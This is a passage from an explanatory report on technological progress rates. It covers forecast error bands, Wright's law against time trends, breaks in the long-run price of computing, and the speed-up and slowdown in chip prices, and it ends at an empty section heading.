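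Forecast errors fell as the window of past data grew from four changes to sixteen, by roughly as much as a constant-rate model predicts. If rates changed often, including older data would have made the forecasts worse. Less than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test longer windows. Beyond about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast.

The table below compares the three versions of the band for the transistor example. Its last column uses a θ of 0.63, although the transistor record alone suggests only 0.19.

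| Years ahead | Price falls by a factor of | 95% band, 20 past changes | 95% band, 5 past changes | 95% band, 20 past changes, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | × or ÷ 1.6 | × or ÷ 1.7 | × or ÷ 1.6 |
| 5 | 12 | × or ÷ 3.2 | × or ÷ 4.4 | × or ÷ 4.7 |
| 10 | 148 | × or ÷ 6.2 | × or ÷ 13 | × or ÷ 11.5 |
| 20 | 22,000 | × or ÷ 20 | × or ÷ 110 | × or ÷ 56 |

One of their real forecasts can now be checked. Starting from the 2013 solar module price of $0.82 per watt, their method gives a central forecast of about $0.30 for 2023, in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about 30% too high, which is good for a ten-year forecast. It is a weak test of the method's error band, though, because with correlated shocks the band ran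 from $0.07 to $1.26.

### Five slow years

The same model shows how much a measured rate can change while the true rate stays constant. If the natural logarithm of the transistor price falls by 0.50 a year for five years and by 0.35 a year for the next five, the yearly price fall shrinks from 39% to 30%. The time the price takes to halve lengthens from 1.4 to 2.0 years, which would look like a slowdown on a chart.

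Each five-year average has a variance of K²/5, so the difference between two of them has a variance of 2K²/5. With K = 0.24, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.24 × √0.4, or 0.15. The apparent slowdown is one standard deviation, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in three even if the drift were constant. Correlated shocks with θ = 0.63 raise the standard deviation to 0.19. Even with independent shocks, the rate would have to drop from 0.50 to about 0.20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Establishing a change of 0.15 would take about twenty years of data on each side of it.

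A forecaster who projects the slower rate will get the price wrong if the slowdown was only noise. Over ten years, the difference between 0.50 and 0.35 a year changes the forecast price by a factor of 4.5. Since longer windows gave better forecasts, the sensible choice after five slow years is to use the average of all ten, 0.425.

Transistors were steadier than most technologies that improve as fast. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility (K) rises with the rate of improvement, approximately as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly fall in log cost. By this formula, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year would have a K of 0.40, and its average rate over five years would typically change by 0.25 from one five-year period to the next. For a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, the typical change would be 0.06. In both cases the typical change is at least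 half of the rate itself.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

The main rival to the time trend is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from a study of aeroplane manufacturing. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (all units made so far) doubles. In logarithms,

y = y₀ + ωx

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is a negative number called the experience exponent. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^ω. According to a survey that *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) cites, the vast majority of estimates lie between a 5% and a 40% fall per doubling.

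Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production rather than to time, but it implies a constant yearly rate of change in cost if production grows steadily. When cumulative production grows at a logarithmic rate r, log cost changes by ω × r every year, where ω is the exponent in Wright's law. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω, r and the drift (the average yearly change in log cost) separately. For transistors, ω was −0.849 (a 44% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production) and r was 0.582, which gives a product of −0.494, almost the same as the measured drift of −0.498. For solar modules, the product and the drift were both −0.121.

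Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law, the time trend and four other laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to all the data before a given year and scored its forecasts for later years. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts. The time trend was almost as accurate, though the gap grew slightly at long horizons, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. A law based only on each year's output, which represents economies of scale, was less accurate at short range. A formula proposed by William Nordhaus, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

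Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method and its five-change windows. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. Wright's law still did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Stephan Alberth (2008) had found Wright's law vastly superior, but he used different data and measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

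The results are so close because cumulative production grows very smoothly. Suppose a product's output grows by 10% a year and its cumulative production is ten times its annual output. If output in one year is 30% below plan, cumulative production still grows by 7% instead of 10%. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, yearly growth in PVC output had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.024 for cumulative PVC production. Regressing on a variable that rises by nearly the same amount every year is nearly the same as regressing on time. Their formula for the forecast errors of Wright's law also reduces to K²(τ + τ²/m) when production growth is constant. Only large swings in production growth could distinguish the two laws, and few of the records contain such swings.

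### When production growth changes

The two laws give different forecasts once production growth changes. If the growth of cumulative transistor production had halved, from 0.582 to 0.291 a year, then under Wright's law the yearly fall in price would have slowed from 39% to 22%. A decade of progress would have cut the price by a factor of 12 instead of 140. An analyst looking only at prices would report a trend break, even though the relation between cost and production had not changed.

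If annual production levels off, cost falls more slowly each year, so the trend bends gradually instead of breaking. With the solar figures, log cost falls by 0.12 in the first year after output levels off, by 0.05 in the sixth and by 0.03 in the eleventh, because each year's output adds a smaller proportion to the cumulative total.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind power, at their current pace of growth, would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow down before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs even so keep falling at their past yearly rate, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law and plausible scenarios for deployment. They regard the difference as small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and write that the best method "remains an open question".

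All of this assumes that production drives costs down. Lower costs may also raise production, since cheaper products sell better, and some progress may come from research that would have happened anyway. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports Nordhaus's argument that estimates of the exponent that leave out such outside progress are too high, and that realistic values are below 0.5. The transistor's 0.85 is well above that. In Lafond and colleagues' table, cars and milk have the largest exponents, at 2.8 and 2.6. Their production grew by less than 3% a year, so even a modest yearly improvement implies a very large effect per doubling of production. More plausibly, much of that improvement had other causes.

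Forecasts depend on how much of the fall in transistor prices came from production and how much from outside progress. If each accounted for half, the true exponent would be about 0.42, and halving production growth would reduce the yearly fall in log price from 0.50 to 0.37. If production accounted for the whole fall, the same slowdown would reduce it to 0.25.

Wartime production offers a better test, because governments ordered ships and aircraft for the war regardless of price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied the Second World War for this reason and, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, found that higher demand did lower costs, but that Wright's law and a plain time trend predicted costs about equally well. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology therefore has some reason to use Wright's law, while a forecaster who expects production to grow as before loses little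 by using the time trend.

### Parts that improve at different rates

A product's progress can also slow while each of its parts keeps a constant rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen over the long term. They suggest that larger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install.

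Suppose the turbine gets 4% cheaper each year while the other costs of wind power stay constant, and each makes up half of the total at first. The total then falls by 2% a year. After twenty years the turbine accounts for 31% of the total, which is falling by 1.2% a year, and after forty years the total is falling by less than 0.7% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and then level off near $35. They expect no such floor for solar power, because the modules and the rest of the system have both become about 12% cheaper each year.

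The data can't yet show that forecasting the parts of wind costs separately is more accurate, because the difference between the detailed model and simpler ones was not statistically significant in out-of-sample tests. The detailed model does give a reason to expect a slowdown in the decline of wind costs before it appears in the total, much as Moore's breakdown of chip progress did for chips in 1975.

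## Has progress in computing and other hardware kept one rate over the long run?

Many of the price records behind those forecasts cover only a few decades, but computing has a far longer record. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered the speeds and costs of 253 devices in a series that runs from pen-and-paper arithmetic in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006.

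### Clerks and computers on one scale

On Nordhaus's scale, a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 has one unit of computing power. He rated machines from before the Second World War by how fast they could add, since most did nothing else, and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For computers from the war to about 1975, he used a formula that combines calculation time with memory, word length and the time for input and output. For later machines, he used benchmark suites. The VAX 11/780, a minicomputer often used as a reference machine, has about 150 million units.

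Every link between two measures can add an error, so Nordhaus also compared the two ends of the chain directly. A Dell computer did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. That made it 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index. Over 150 years, this gap changes the growth rate by less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

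The total gain in computing depends on the measure used. From 1850 to 2006, raw speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, speed per inflation-adjusted dollar by 7 trillion, and speed per hour's wages by 73 trillion. Nordhaus gives the full range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. The average yearly logarithmic growth rates are much closer, at 18%, 19% and 21%, but they don't describe growth in either half of the record.

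### The break in the 1940s

Before World War II, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and computing improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as the economy. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price of computing power and allowed its slope to change every ten years from 1945.

| Period | Yearly fall in log price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
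| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The best single break date is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. A forecaster who projected 3% annual growth from 1945 would have expected computing power per dollar to rise by about a third in ten years, but at the rate in the table it rose about 90-fold.

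The early data are poor. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. But an error that large, spread over the ninety years before World War II, changes the annual growth rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

The performance measure also changes in about 1944, which is more worrying, but changing the measure would shift the index's level, not produce sixty years of faster growth. Addition speed alone, which requires no change of measure, grew at nearly the same rate as the index from 1900 to 1978.

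Permanent shocks could also cause a false break, because Nordhaus fitted his lines to price levels rather than yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.36 for a technology that improves by 45% a year. If correlated shocks of that size had hit computing throughout, the average rates before and after the break would typically differ by about 0.08 by chance. The actual difference is about 0.42, so the break is real under any reasonable assumption about the noise.

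The second acceleration, in the 1980s, is less certain. Nordhaus reports that the price of computing fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards, and the change in 1985 is highly significant in his regression. But if shocks to the price are permanent and correlated, the difference is only about two standard deviations, which is not enough to establish a break whose date was chosen after looking at the data. A ten-year average would typically miss the true rate by 16 percentage points, so even rates of 22% and 74% are compatible with a constant rate of 45%.

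The mix of machines in the sample also changed. The median machine had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, presumably because the sample now included small personal computers as well as mainframes. The measured rate also depends on the benchmark. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 62% a year on Nordhaus's index but by 52% on WorldBench, a test for personal computers. Nordhaus could not determine when or why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

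### Smooth acceleration or a single break?

Nagy and colleagues looked for changes in the rate of progress in storage and communication as well as calculation. Their six measures are how much data fits in a given volume, how fast data moves through a cable, how many calculations are done per second, and a per-dollar version of each. The records run from punch cards to optical discs, from single wires to optical fibre, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

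They fitted a curve that includes constant growth as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance in year t, and α and β set the curve's starting level and initial speed. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential, and the doubling time shrinks every year by 0.693 times the size of λ. For example, with λ = −0.058, a doubling time of five years in 1900 would fall to three years by 1950 and one year by 2000. It would reach zero around 2024, when the formula gives infinite performance.

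All six estimates of λ were significantly below zero. This test avoids the main difficulty of searching for a break, which is choosing an unknown date. But the model assumes that deviations from the curve fade with time, so it probably overstates the evidence if shocks are permanent.

Nagy and colleagues then compared this curve with two other kinds of acceleration. One was a pair of exponentials that meet at a break, and the other was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. By BIC, which penalises extra parameters, the pair of exponentials scored better than the smooth curve on five of the six measures, and the smooth curve scored better than the double exponential on four. All these differences were too small to be conclusive.

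It is hard to distinguish a steady rise in the growth rate from a single jump. Suppose log growth rises steadily from 5% to 45% a year over a century. The best description with one break is 15% a year for the first fifty years and 35% for the next fifty. That single step accounts for three quarters of the variation in the steady rise, measured by squared differences from the overall average of 25%. Three quarters of the evidence against a constant rate therefore supports both descriptions equally, and only the remaining quarter can help the analyst choose between them.

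Farmer and Lafond's results imply yearly shocks large enough, at this average rate, that an analyst who knew both curves in advance and had data for every year would still pick the wrong one about one time in six. Real analysts would probably make more errors, because they have to estimate the curves, usually from records with gaps. The choice greatly affects forecasts. Over the following twenty years, performance would rise about 18,000-fold if the acceleration continued but only 1,100-fold at a constant 35%.

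A break in the rate can be told apart from a smooth acceleration when the change is abrupt enough, as it was in computing. Growth of 3% a year means a doubling time of about 23 years. If the doubling time had shrunk in a straight line from 23 years in 1900 to one year in 2000, it would have been 12 years in 1950. In Nordhaus's data, the price of computing power was halving every year and a half by then. A break in the 1940s describes computing much better than this smooth curve does. Storage and communication may be different, but the fits by Nagy and colleagues don't settle whether they are.

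Nagy and colleagues doubt that any of these trends can be extrapolated far. Growth towards infinity has to stop somewhere, and they mention physical limits on computation and the cost of a chip factory, which was doubling every three years. Their estimates of when the curves would reach infinity are also too uncertain to be useful. They are wary of the version with a break because a trend that has changed once may change again, and the model cannot predict when. All their comparisons measure how well a curve fits past data, which they acknowledge is an unreliable guide to how well it forecasts.

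### Twenty-eight technologies, each with its own rate

The six records came from a 2006 study by Koh and Magee, who fitted a constant rate to each. Magee and colleagues later extended this approach to 71 measures of performance in 28 technologies. They reported roughly constant rates between 3.1% and 65% a year, the range that Benson and Magee cite. Performance doubles every 22 years at the lowest rate and every 13 months at the highest.

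Basnet and Magee (2016) propose an explanation for this pattern in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows roughly exponentially. A technology benefits less from this growth if its parts interact strongly. Chip designers can often change one part without disturbing the rest, but a change to a motor or engine is likely to affect its heat, its weight and the neighbouring parts, so many new ideas can't be used. Technologies also differ in how much they gain from a change in size. If these features are fixed, each technology should keep its own rate of improvement.

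The evidence for a constant rate is mostly that straight lines fit the data well on a logarithmic scale. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) lists 11 of the 28 technologies, with between 6 and 22 data points each. The R² of the fits, the share of the variation that the line explains, is between 0.78 and 0.99. But a high R² is weak evidence of a constant rate. In the example where growth rises from 5% to 45% a year, a straight line still has an R² of 0.96, because the overall rise in performance accounts for nearly all the variation.

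Rates fitted to records of different lengths are more informative. Woo and Magee's tables make this possible for several technologies.

| Technology and measure | Start of record | Yearly rate fitted up to each date |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 1881 | 5.5% to 1929, 3.5% to 1966, 2.9% to 1993 |
| CT scanners, resolution per scan time | 1971 | 181% to 1976, 85% to 1985, 37% to 2006 |
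| Magnetic tape, storage per dollar | 1952 | 10.5% to 1984, 14.4% to 1994, 24.6% to 2004 |
| Wireless, data per second | 1946 | 15.5% to 1993, 18.8% to 2001, 26.0% to 2009 |
| Microprocessors, transistors per chip | 1972 | 38% to 1985, 32% to 1999, 36% to 2006 |

Microprocessors, internet backbones and camera sensors each stayed close to one rate, but the other four technologies in the table did not. The fall in the motor figures implies that growth after 1929 averaged little more than 1% a year, yet the line through the whole motor record has an R² of 0.83. "Roughly constant" is fair as a comparison between these technologies, since a motor never improves as fast as a microprocessor, but it is much less accurate for each technology over time.

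### Does improvement slow down as a product spreads?

Woo and Magee used these records to test whether progress slows once a market matures and nearly everyone has bought the product. It should slow if competition between firms drives improvement, but not if the rate depends on the technology itself.

They matched each of 18 products in the United States, from cars and dishwashers to MRI scanners, with its core technology. For each product, they compared the rate of improvement up to the year when 10% of potential users had one with the rate up to the year when 50% did. The rate up to the 50% year was lower for ten products and higher for eight.

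Neither of two statistical tests showed a general slowdown. The sign test counts only the direction of each difference. If increases and decreases were equally likely, ten or more decreases among 18 products would occur about 41% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the relative size of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.91.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Both periods start in the same year, so the later one contains the earlier one. For cars, the periods are 1896–1915 and 1896–1925. If the rate of improvement had halved in 1915, from 13% to 6.5% a year, the rate fitted to the longer period would have fallen only to about 11%. Many records also begin long before the product did. The "early" period for clothes dryers starts in 1881, 55 years before the first dryer went on sale, because the record tracks electric motors.

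Five of the 18 products use that same motor record, and all five count as slowdowns. Woo and Magee repeated the tests without the technologies that several products share and reached the same conclusion, but with fewer pairs. Even 18 independent pairs would give the sign test little power. At least 13 of them would have to be slowdowns for the result to be significant at the 5% level, and if two thirds of all products slowed down, a sample of 18 would include that many only about 41% of the time.

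More fundamentally, both tests detect only shifts in a common direction. Between the two periods, the rate for CT scanners fell by half and the rate for MRI scanners rose by three quarters, and these changes cancel out in the sign test. Woo and Magee's result is evidence against the idea that technologies generally improve more slowly as their markets fill, but it does not imply that any one technology kept a constant rate.

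### A steady rate from a series of S-curves

One explanation for steady growth is that new technologies keep taking over from old ones. In steve.blog's *transcending moores law* (2009), a technology investor argues that this succession makes a general capability such as computation grow exponentially, even though each technology follows an S-curve.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for such S-curves within a single industry. They took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, measured in transistors per square millimetre, and fitted a sum of logistic curves:

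T(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + exp(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Each wave i has a ceiling Kᵢ, a growth rate rᵢ and a midpoint τᵢ. The fits were compared using AICc, which, like BIC, penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Two exponentials, with doubling times of 17 months until the early 1970s and 33 months after that, scored −26. Two waves scored −40 and six waves −46.

The six waves have midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link them to particular advances, including the silicon gate around 1971 and a new kind of ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. In a typical wave, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth every nine years is equivalent to doubling every 33 months, the same rate as in the later of the two exponentials. Density can therefore grow at a steady rate over the long run even if it rises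 in bursts.

It is harder to say whether the waves are real. The procedure that set the starting values searched for steep stretches followed by at least four nearly flat years, and it favored flat stretches, so it was likely to find pauses. Fitting six waves also takes 18 parameters for only 55 years of data. Burg and Ausubel say they limited overfitting by estimating the timing and length of the waves directly from the data, but those estimates are still fitted to the same data.

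They also reject exponential growth partly because the deviations from it are correlated, with every point since 1999 above the line. A random walk with constant drift also produces such runs, but they did not include one in the comparison. Chip makers introduce new manufacturing processes every few years, so any record of the densest chip should show some steps.

Even if the waves are real, they produce a steady rate only if they come at regular intervals and each is as large as the last. If tenfold waves came every twelve years instead of every nine, density would double every 43 months instead of every 33. Waves that came at ever shorter intervals would produce the acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found. Burg and Ausubel project one or possibly two more waves before density levels off, but call the step behind this projection speculative. Intel stopped publishing the necessary data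 in 2014.

Nordhaus's figures also fit poorly with the idea that changes in technology explain changes in the rate of progress. Transistors began to replace vacuum tubes in computers in the mid-1950s, but his regression finds no significant change in the rate in 1955. The fastest decade, 1985–95, came well after the microprocessor arrived and before anything replaced it. The microprocessor era can always be divided into smaller waves, but Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that an analyst who is free to choose the segments can tell any story.

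### How the length of the record changes the answer

An analyst with only five or six years of Burg and Ausubel's data could see density double every 22 months or hardly grow at all, depending on the starting year. Over several decades the same data look like steady growth. Nordhaus's computer prices show a similar dependence on the period:

| Years in the record | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|
| 1850–1940 | Slow and roughly constant progress |
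| 1945–65 | Fast and constant progress, at 43% to 45% a year |
| 1945–85 | A gradual slowdown, from 45% to 22% |
| 1975–95 | A sudden acceleration, from 22% to 74% |
| 1850–2006 | One large break, in the 1940s |

His record also ends in 2006, too early to include most of the slower growth in processor speed that Flamm found after 2005.

A longer record makes it easier to detect a change in the rate of progress, but it does not always give better forecasts after the change. In 1955, a forecaster using the average rate since 1850 would have expected computing power per dollar to rise by a factor of 1.6 over the next ten years. A forecaster using only the average rate of the previous ten years would have expected a factor of 91, which is much closer to the actual factor of about 70.

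In 1985, recent data were a worse guide to the next ten years than the longer record. The rate of the previous ten years implied a ninefold rise, and the average rate since 1945 implied a 38-fold rise. The actual rise was about 1,700-fold, so both forecasts were far too low. In 1955 there was a good reason to discard the older data, since electronic computers worked on different principles from the mechanical calculators before them. No such change explained the slow decade before 1985, and a forecaster had little reason to expect the slow pace to continue.

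## Did chip technology speed up in the 1990s and slow down after 2001?

Aizcorbe and colleagues, who worked at two US government agencies, examined data up to 2004 and accepted that chip technology had sped up in the 1990s, but not that it had slowed down after 2001. In the late 1990s, the price of a microprocessor of a given quality fell by more than half every year, which the economist Dale Jorgenson attributed to faster progress in chip technology. Prices fell more slowly after 2001, so progress in the technology seemed to have slowed down too.

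### Three price records

Statisticians usually adjust chip prices for quality with a matched-model index. They measure how much each chip's price has changed since the previous month or quarter, average these changes, and link the averages over time. Suppose a chip costs $300 and its maker launches one that is 50% faster for the same price. If the maker cuts the old chip's price to $200, the index falls by a third, which matches the fall in the price per unit of speed. If the old chip stays at $300, the index doesn't reflect the improvement.

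Aizcorbe and colleagues used three quality-adjusted series ending in 2004. The series for all integrated circuits is annual and starts in 1975. The other two are quarterly and cover memory chips from 1975 and microprocessors from 1987. All three use Federal Reserve price data from 1992 and other sources before that. The source changes two years before a suspected break, which is a concern, but for memory chips and microprocessors the old and new data moved together in the years they overlapped.

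| Period | All chips, yearly price fall | Microprocessors | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–88 | 24.3% | no data | 31.0% |
| 1988–94 | 18.6% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| 1994–2001 | 47.1% | 63.1% | 48.3% |
| 2001–04 | 28.2% | 40.5% | 11.1% |

From 1994 to 2001, the price of a microprocessor of a given quality fell by 63.1% a year, which reduced it by a factor of about 1,070 over the seven years. At the earlier rate of 30% a year, the factor would have been 12. Even after 2001, microprocessor prices fell faster than they had before 1994.

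### Were the changes more than noise?

Aizcorbe and colleagues knew of no earlier statistical test of these swings. They applied the Bai-Perron procedure to changes in log prices rather than their levels, because they found no evidence that price shocks fade.

| Series | First break | Test statistic | Second break | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | Mid-1994 | 40.3 | Late 2001 | 15.8 |
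| Memory chips | Late 1995 | 8.6 | Late 2001 | 9.4 |
| All chips | 1995 | 7.4 | None | 7.3 |
| Critical value, 5% (10%) | | 8.0 (6.6) | | 10.1 (8.5) |

The evidence for the 1994 break in microprocessor prices is very strong. The 2001 break is also significant at the 5% level, although only twelve quarters of data follow it. The second break for memory chips and the single break for all chips are significant only at the 10% level.

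Memory prices are harder to test because they follow gluts and shortages. They plunged from late 1995 to mid-1998, after manufacturers had added a lot of capacity, then held almost steady until late 2000. The average for 1994–2001 therefore combines a steep fall with a period of little change.

### Markups, costs and other quality

A price can fall because a product becomes cheaper to make or because its maker accepts a smaller profit. Aizcorbe and colleagues separated the two with the identity

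price per transistor = (price / cost) × (cost per transistor)

The markup is the ratio of price to cost. They calculated it from company accounts as 1/(1 − B), where B is operating profit as a share of sales, so a company with a 30% margin sells at 1.43 times its average cost. They calculated the cost per transistor by dividing operating costs by the number of transistors in all the chips shipped. The microprocessor figures come from Intel and the memory figures from Micron, the largest American memory maker.

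Transistor counts miss some improvements, so the calculation also includes a residual, which is the difference between the change in the quality-adjusted price and the change in the price per transistor.

| Change per year | Memory, 1990–95 | Memory, 1995–2001 | Memory, 2001–04 | Processors, 1988–94 | Processors, 1994–2001 | Processors, 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | −14.9% | −53.6% | −11.1% | −30.0% | −63.1% | −40.5% |
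| Price per transistor | −13.6% | −53.1% | −16.6% | −30.2% | −38.1% | −17.1% |
| Markup | +14.5% | −14.7% | +10.9% | +2.8% | −5.3% | +11.2% |
| Cost per transistor | −24.6% | −45.0% | −24.8% | −32.1% | −34.7% | −25.5% |
| Residual, in points | −1.2 | −0.5 | +5.5 | +0.2 | −25.0 | −23.4 |

The markup and cost changes multiply. For memory in 1995–2001, 0.853 × 0.550 = 0.469, which is a fall of 53.1% a year in the price per transistor. In logarithms the contributions add up, so the same figures give each one's share of a swing:

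| Swing in the rate of price decline | Markup | Cost per transistor | Other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, faster after 1995 | 48% | 52% | About zero |
| Memory, slower after 2001 | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Processors, faster after 1994 | 13% | 6% | 81% |
| Processors, slower after 2001 | 34% | 28% | 39% |

About half of the speed-up in the decline of memory prices came from Micron's markup, which rose before 1995 and then shrank. The markup could not shrink forever, because a company cannot keep selling below cost. A forecaster in 2001 who projected the previous six years' rate would have expected memory prices to fall tenfold by 2004, but they fell by about 30%.

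Intel's cost per transistor fell only slightly faster after 1994 than before. Most of the faster decline in processor prices is in the residual. Aizcorbe and colleagues suggest that it reflects better chip designs, with built-in fast memory and quicker connections to the rest of the computer, and buyers willing to pay more for speed as they began to use the internet and graphics-heavy software. Laptop benchmark scores rose faster in 1994–98 than in 1990–94, which supports this explanation. But the residual also contains any measurement error, so this part of the speed-up is the least certain.

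The explanation for the slower fall in processor prices after 2001 depends on how the changes are measured. Aizcorbe and colleagues worked in percentage points, where the residual hardly changed, and attributed nearly all of the slowdown to markups and costs. Yet their figures imply that improvement in quality other than transistor count slowed substantially, from 68% a year in 1994–2001 to 39% a year in 2001–04. The split between markup and cost also depends heavily on the start date. If the later period starts in 2000 instead of 2001, the markup's contribution shrinks from 16.5 points to 5.

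### Jorgenson's two-year cycle

Jorgenson had argued in 2001 that prices fell faster because technology cycles had become shorter. A cycle is the time chip makers need to reduce the width of a chip's smallest feature by 30%. Each cycle roughly halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), which also halves its cost if a given area of silicon costs the same to process as before. According to the industry's roadmap, cycles shortened from three years to two in the mid-1990s, which would have increased the yearly fall in cost from 21% to 29%.

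The shift from 21% to 29% is too small to explain the price record. In logarithms, it adds about 0.12 to the yearly fall, while the fall in microprocessor prices accelerated by 0.64. Shorter cycles therefore account for less than a fifth of the acceleration. Other economists pointed to competition between Intel and AMD.

The timing is also uncertain. The 2005 edition of the roadmap moved the start of the two-year cycle to 1998, about three years after the price breaks. Aizcorbe and colleagues therefore collected the dates when manufacturers first used each new process for printing circuits. The smallest feature shrank from 10,000 nanometres in 1969 to 600 in 1993, or one cycle every 3.0 years, and then to 65 nanometres by 2005, or one cycle every 1.9 years. Intel's launch dates give almost the same result, with the change in 1994.

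Aizcorbe and colleagues accept, mainly because of these dates, that technology sped up in the 1990s, though by less than prices suggest. The dates show no sign of a slowdown after 2001, since cycles averaged 2.2 years in 1995–2001 and 2.1 years in 2001–05.

Intel also supplied figures for the production cost per transistor of its most advanced high-volume chips. This cost fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. The figures exclude research spending and the effect of shifts towards more expensive or cheaper chips. The company-wide costs in the decomposition include both, so company-wide cost per transistor could have fallen more slowly after 2001 even if the technology kept improving at the same rate. For example, when sales slump, the same research budget is spread over fewer chips.

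Intel's cost figures are weaker evidence than the process dates. Flamm compared two sets of figures, from 2012 and 2015, that Intel presented to investors. For 2004–06, the 2012 set implies that the cost of a transistor fell by 30% a year, while the 2015 set implies 16%. He suspects that Intel had switched from the transistor density of actual chips to a theoretical measure.

### Evidence for a later slowdown

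The two-year cycle ended around 2014. Intel then took more than five years to bring its next process to market. Flamm combined the delay with Intel's forecast of the cost saving and found that the cost of a transistor would have fallen by less than 10% a year, compared with 19% a year for the previous process.

He also looked for a slowdown in prices. Korean export prices for the main type of computer memory fell by 44% a year from 1995 to 1999, by 29% a year from 1999 to early 2005, and by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011. They then rose by 2% a year from late 2011 to late 2016. Prices of flash memory, which keeps its data without power, kept falling, but the rate slowed from 27% a year to 13%.

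These prices include markups, as Micron's did. By 2011, three companies had 80% to 90% of the main memory market, and manufacturers with few rivals may pass on less of a cost reduction. Flamm did not separate markups from costs for memory, so flat prices do not prove that costs stopped falling. However, memory makers told investors that shrinking their circuits was becoming harder.

In Flamm's longer record of memory prices, the speed-up of the 1990s brought the rate of decline back to about what it was in the 1970s. Prices fell by 43% to 46% a year from 1974 to 1985, by only 17% a year in 1990–95, and by 46% a year in 1995–99. Flamm attributes the slow decade before 1995 to trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Asian producers.

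Price declines also slowed for chips that specialist factories make under contract. The quality-adjusted price of these factories' finished silicon wafers fell by 16% in 2005 but by only 8% in 2010, when the data end. Several chip designers later complained that new manufacturing processes no longer made transistors cheaper for them.

Intel could still have been cutting its costs at the time, because it could spread the rising cost of masks, which are used to print circuits, over many wafers. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million for the 2014 process. For a designer who needs only 1,000 wafers, a $14 million set adds $14,000 per wafer, more than the $6,000 to $10,000 it costs to process one. If Intel uses the same set for 500,000 wafers, it adds $28 per wafer. The cost of the same technology can therefore fall at different rates for different companies.

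Flamm collected Intel's list prices for desktop processors from 1996 to 2014. He used them to estimate a hedonic index, which uses a regression of price on a product's features to separate quality changes from price changes. The features included clock rate, number of cores, memory and power use. The table compares this index with a matched-model index of the same prices and with the official US producer price index.

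| Period | Hedonic index, yearly fall | Matched-model index | Official index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 to end of 2001 | 71.5% | 64.0% | 56.8% |
| End of 2001 to early 2004 | 49.6% | 48.9% | 47.1% |
| Early 2004 to start of 2006 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 25.2% |
| Start of 2006 to start of 2009 | 35.4% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Start of 2009 to late 2010 | 13.3% | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Late 2010 to mid-2014 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

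### A rival index with no slowdown

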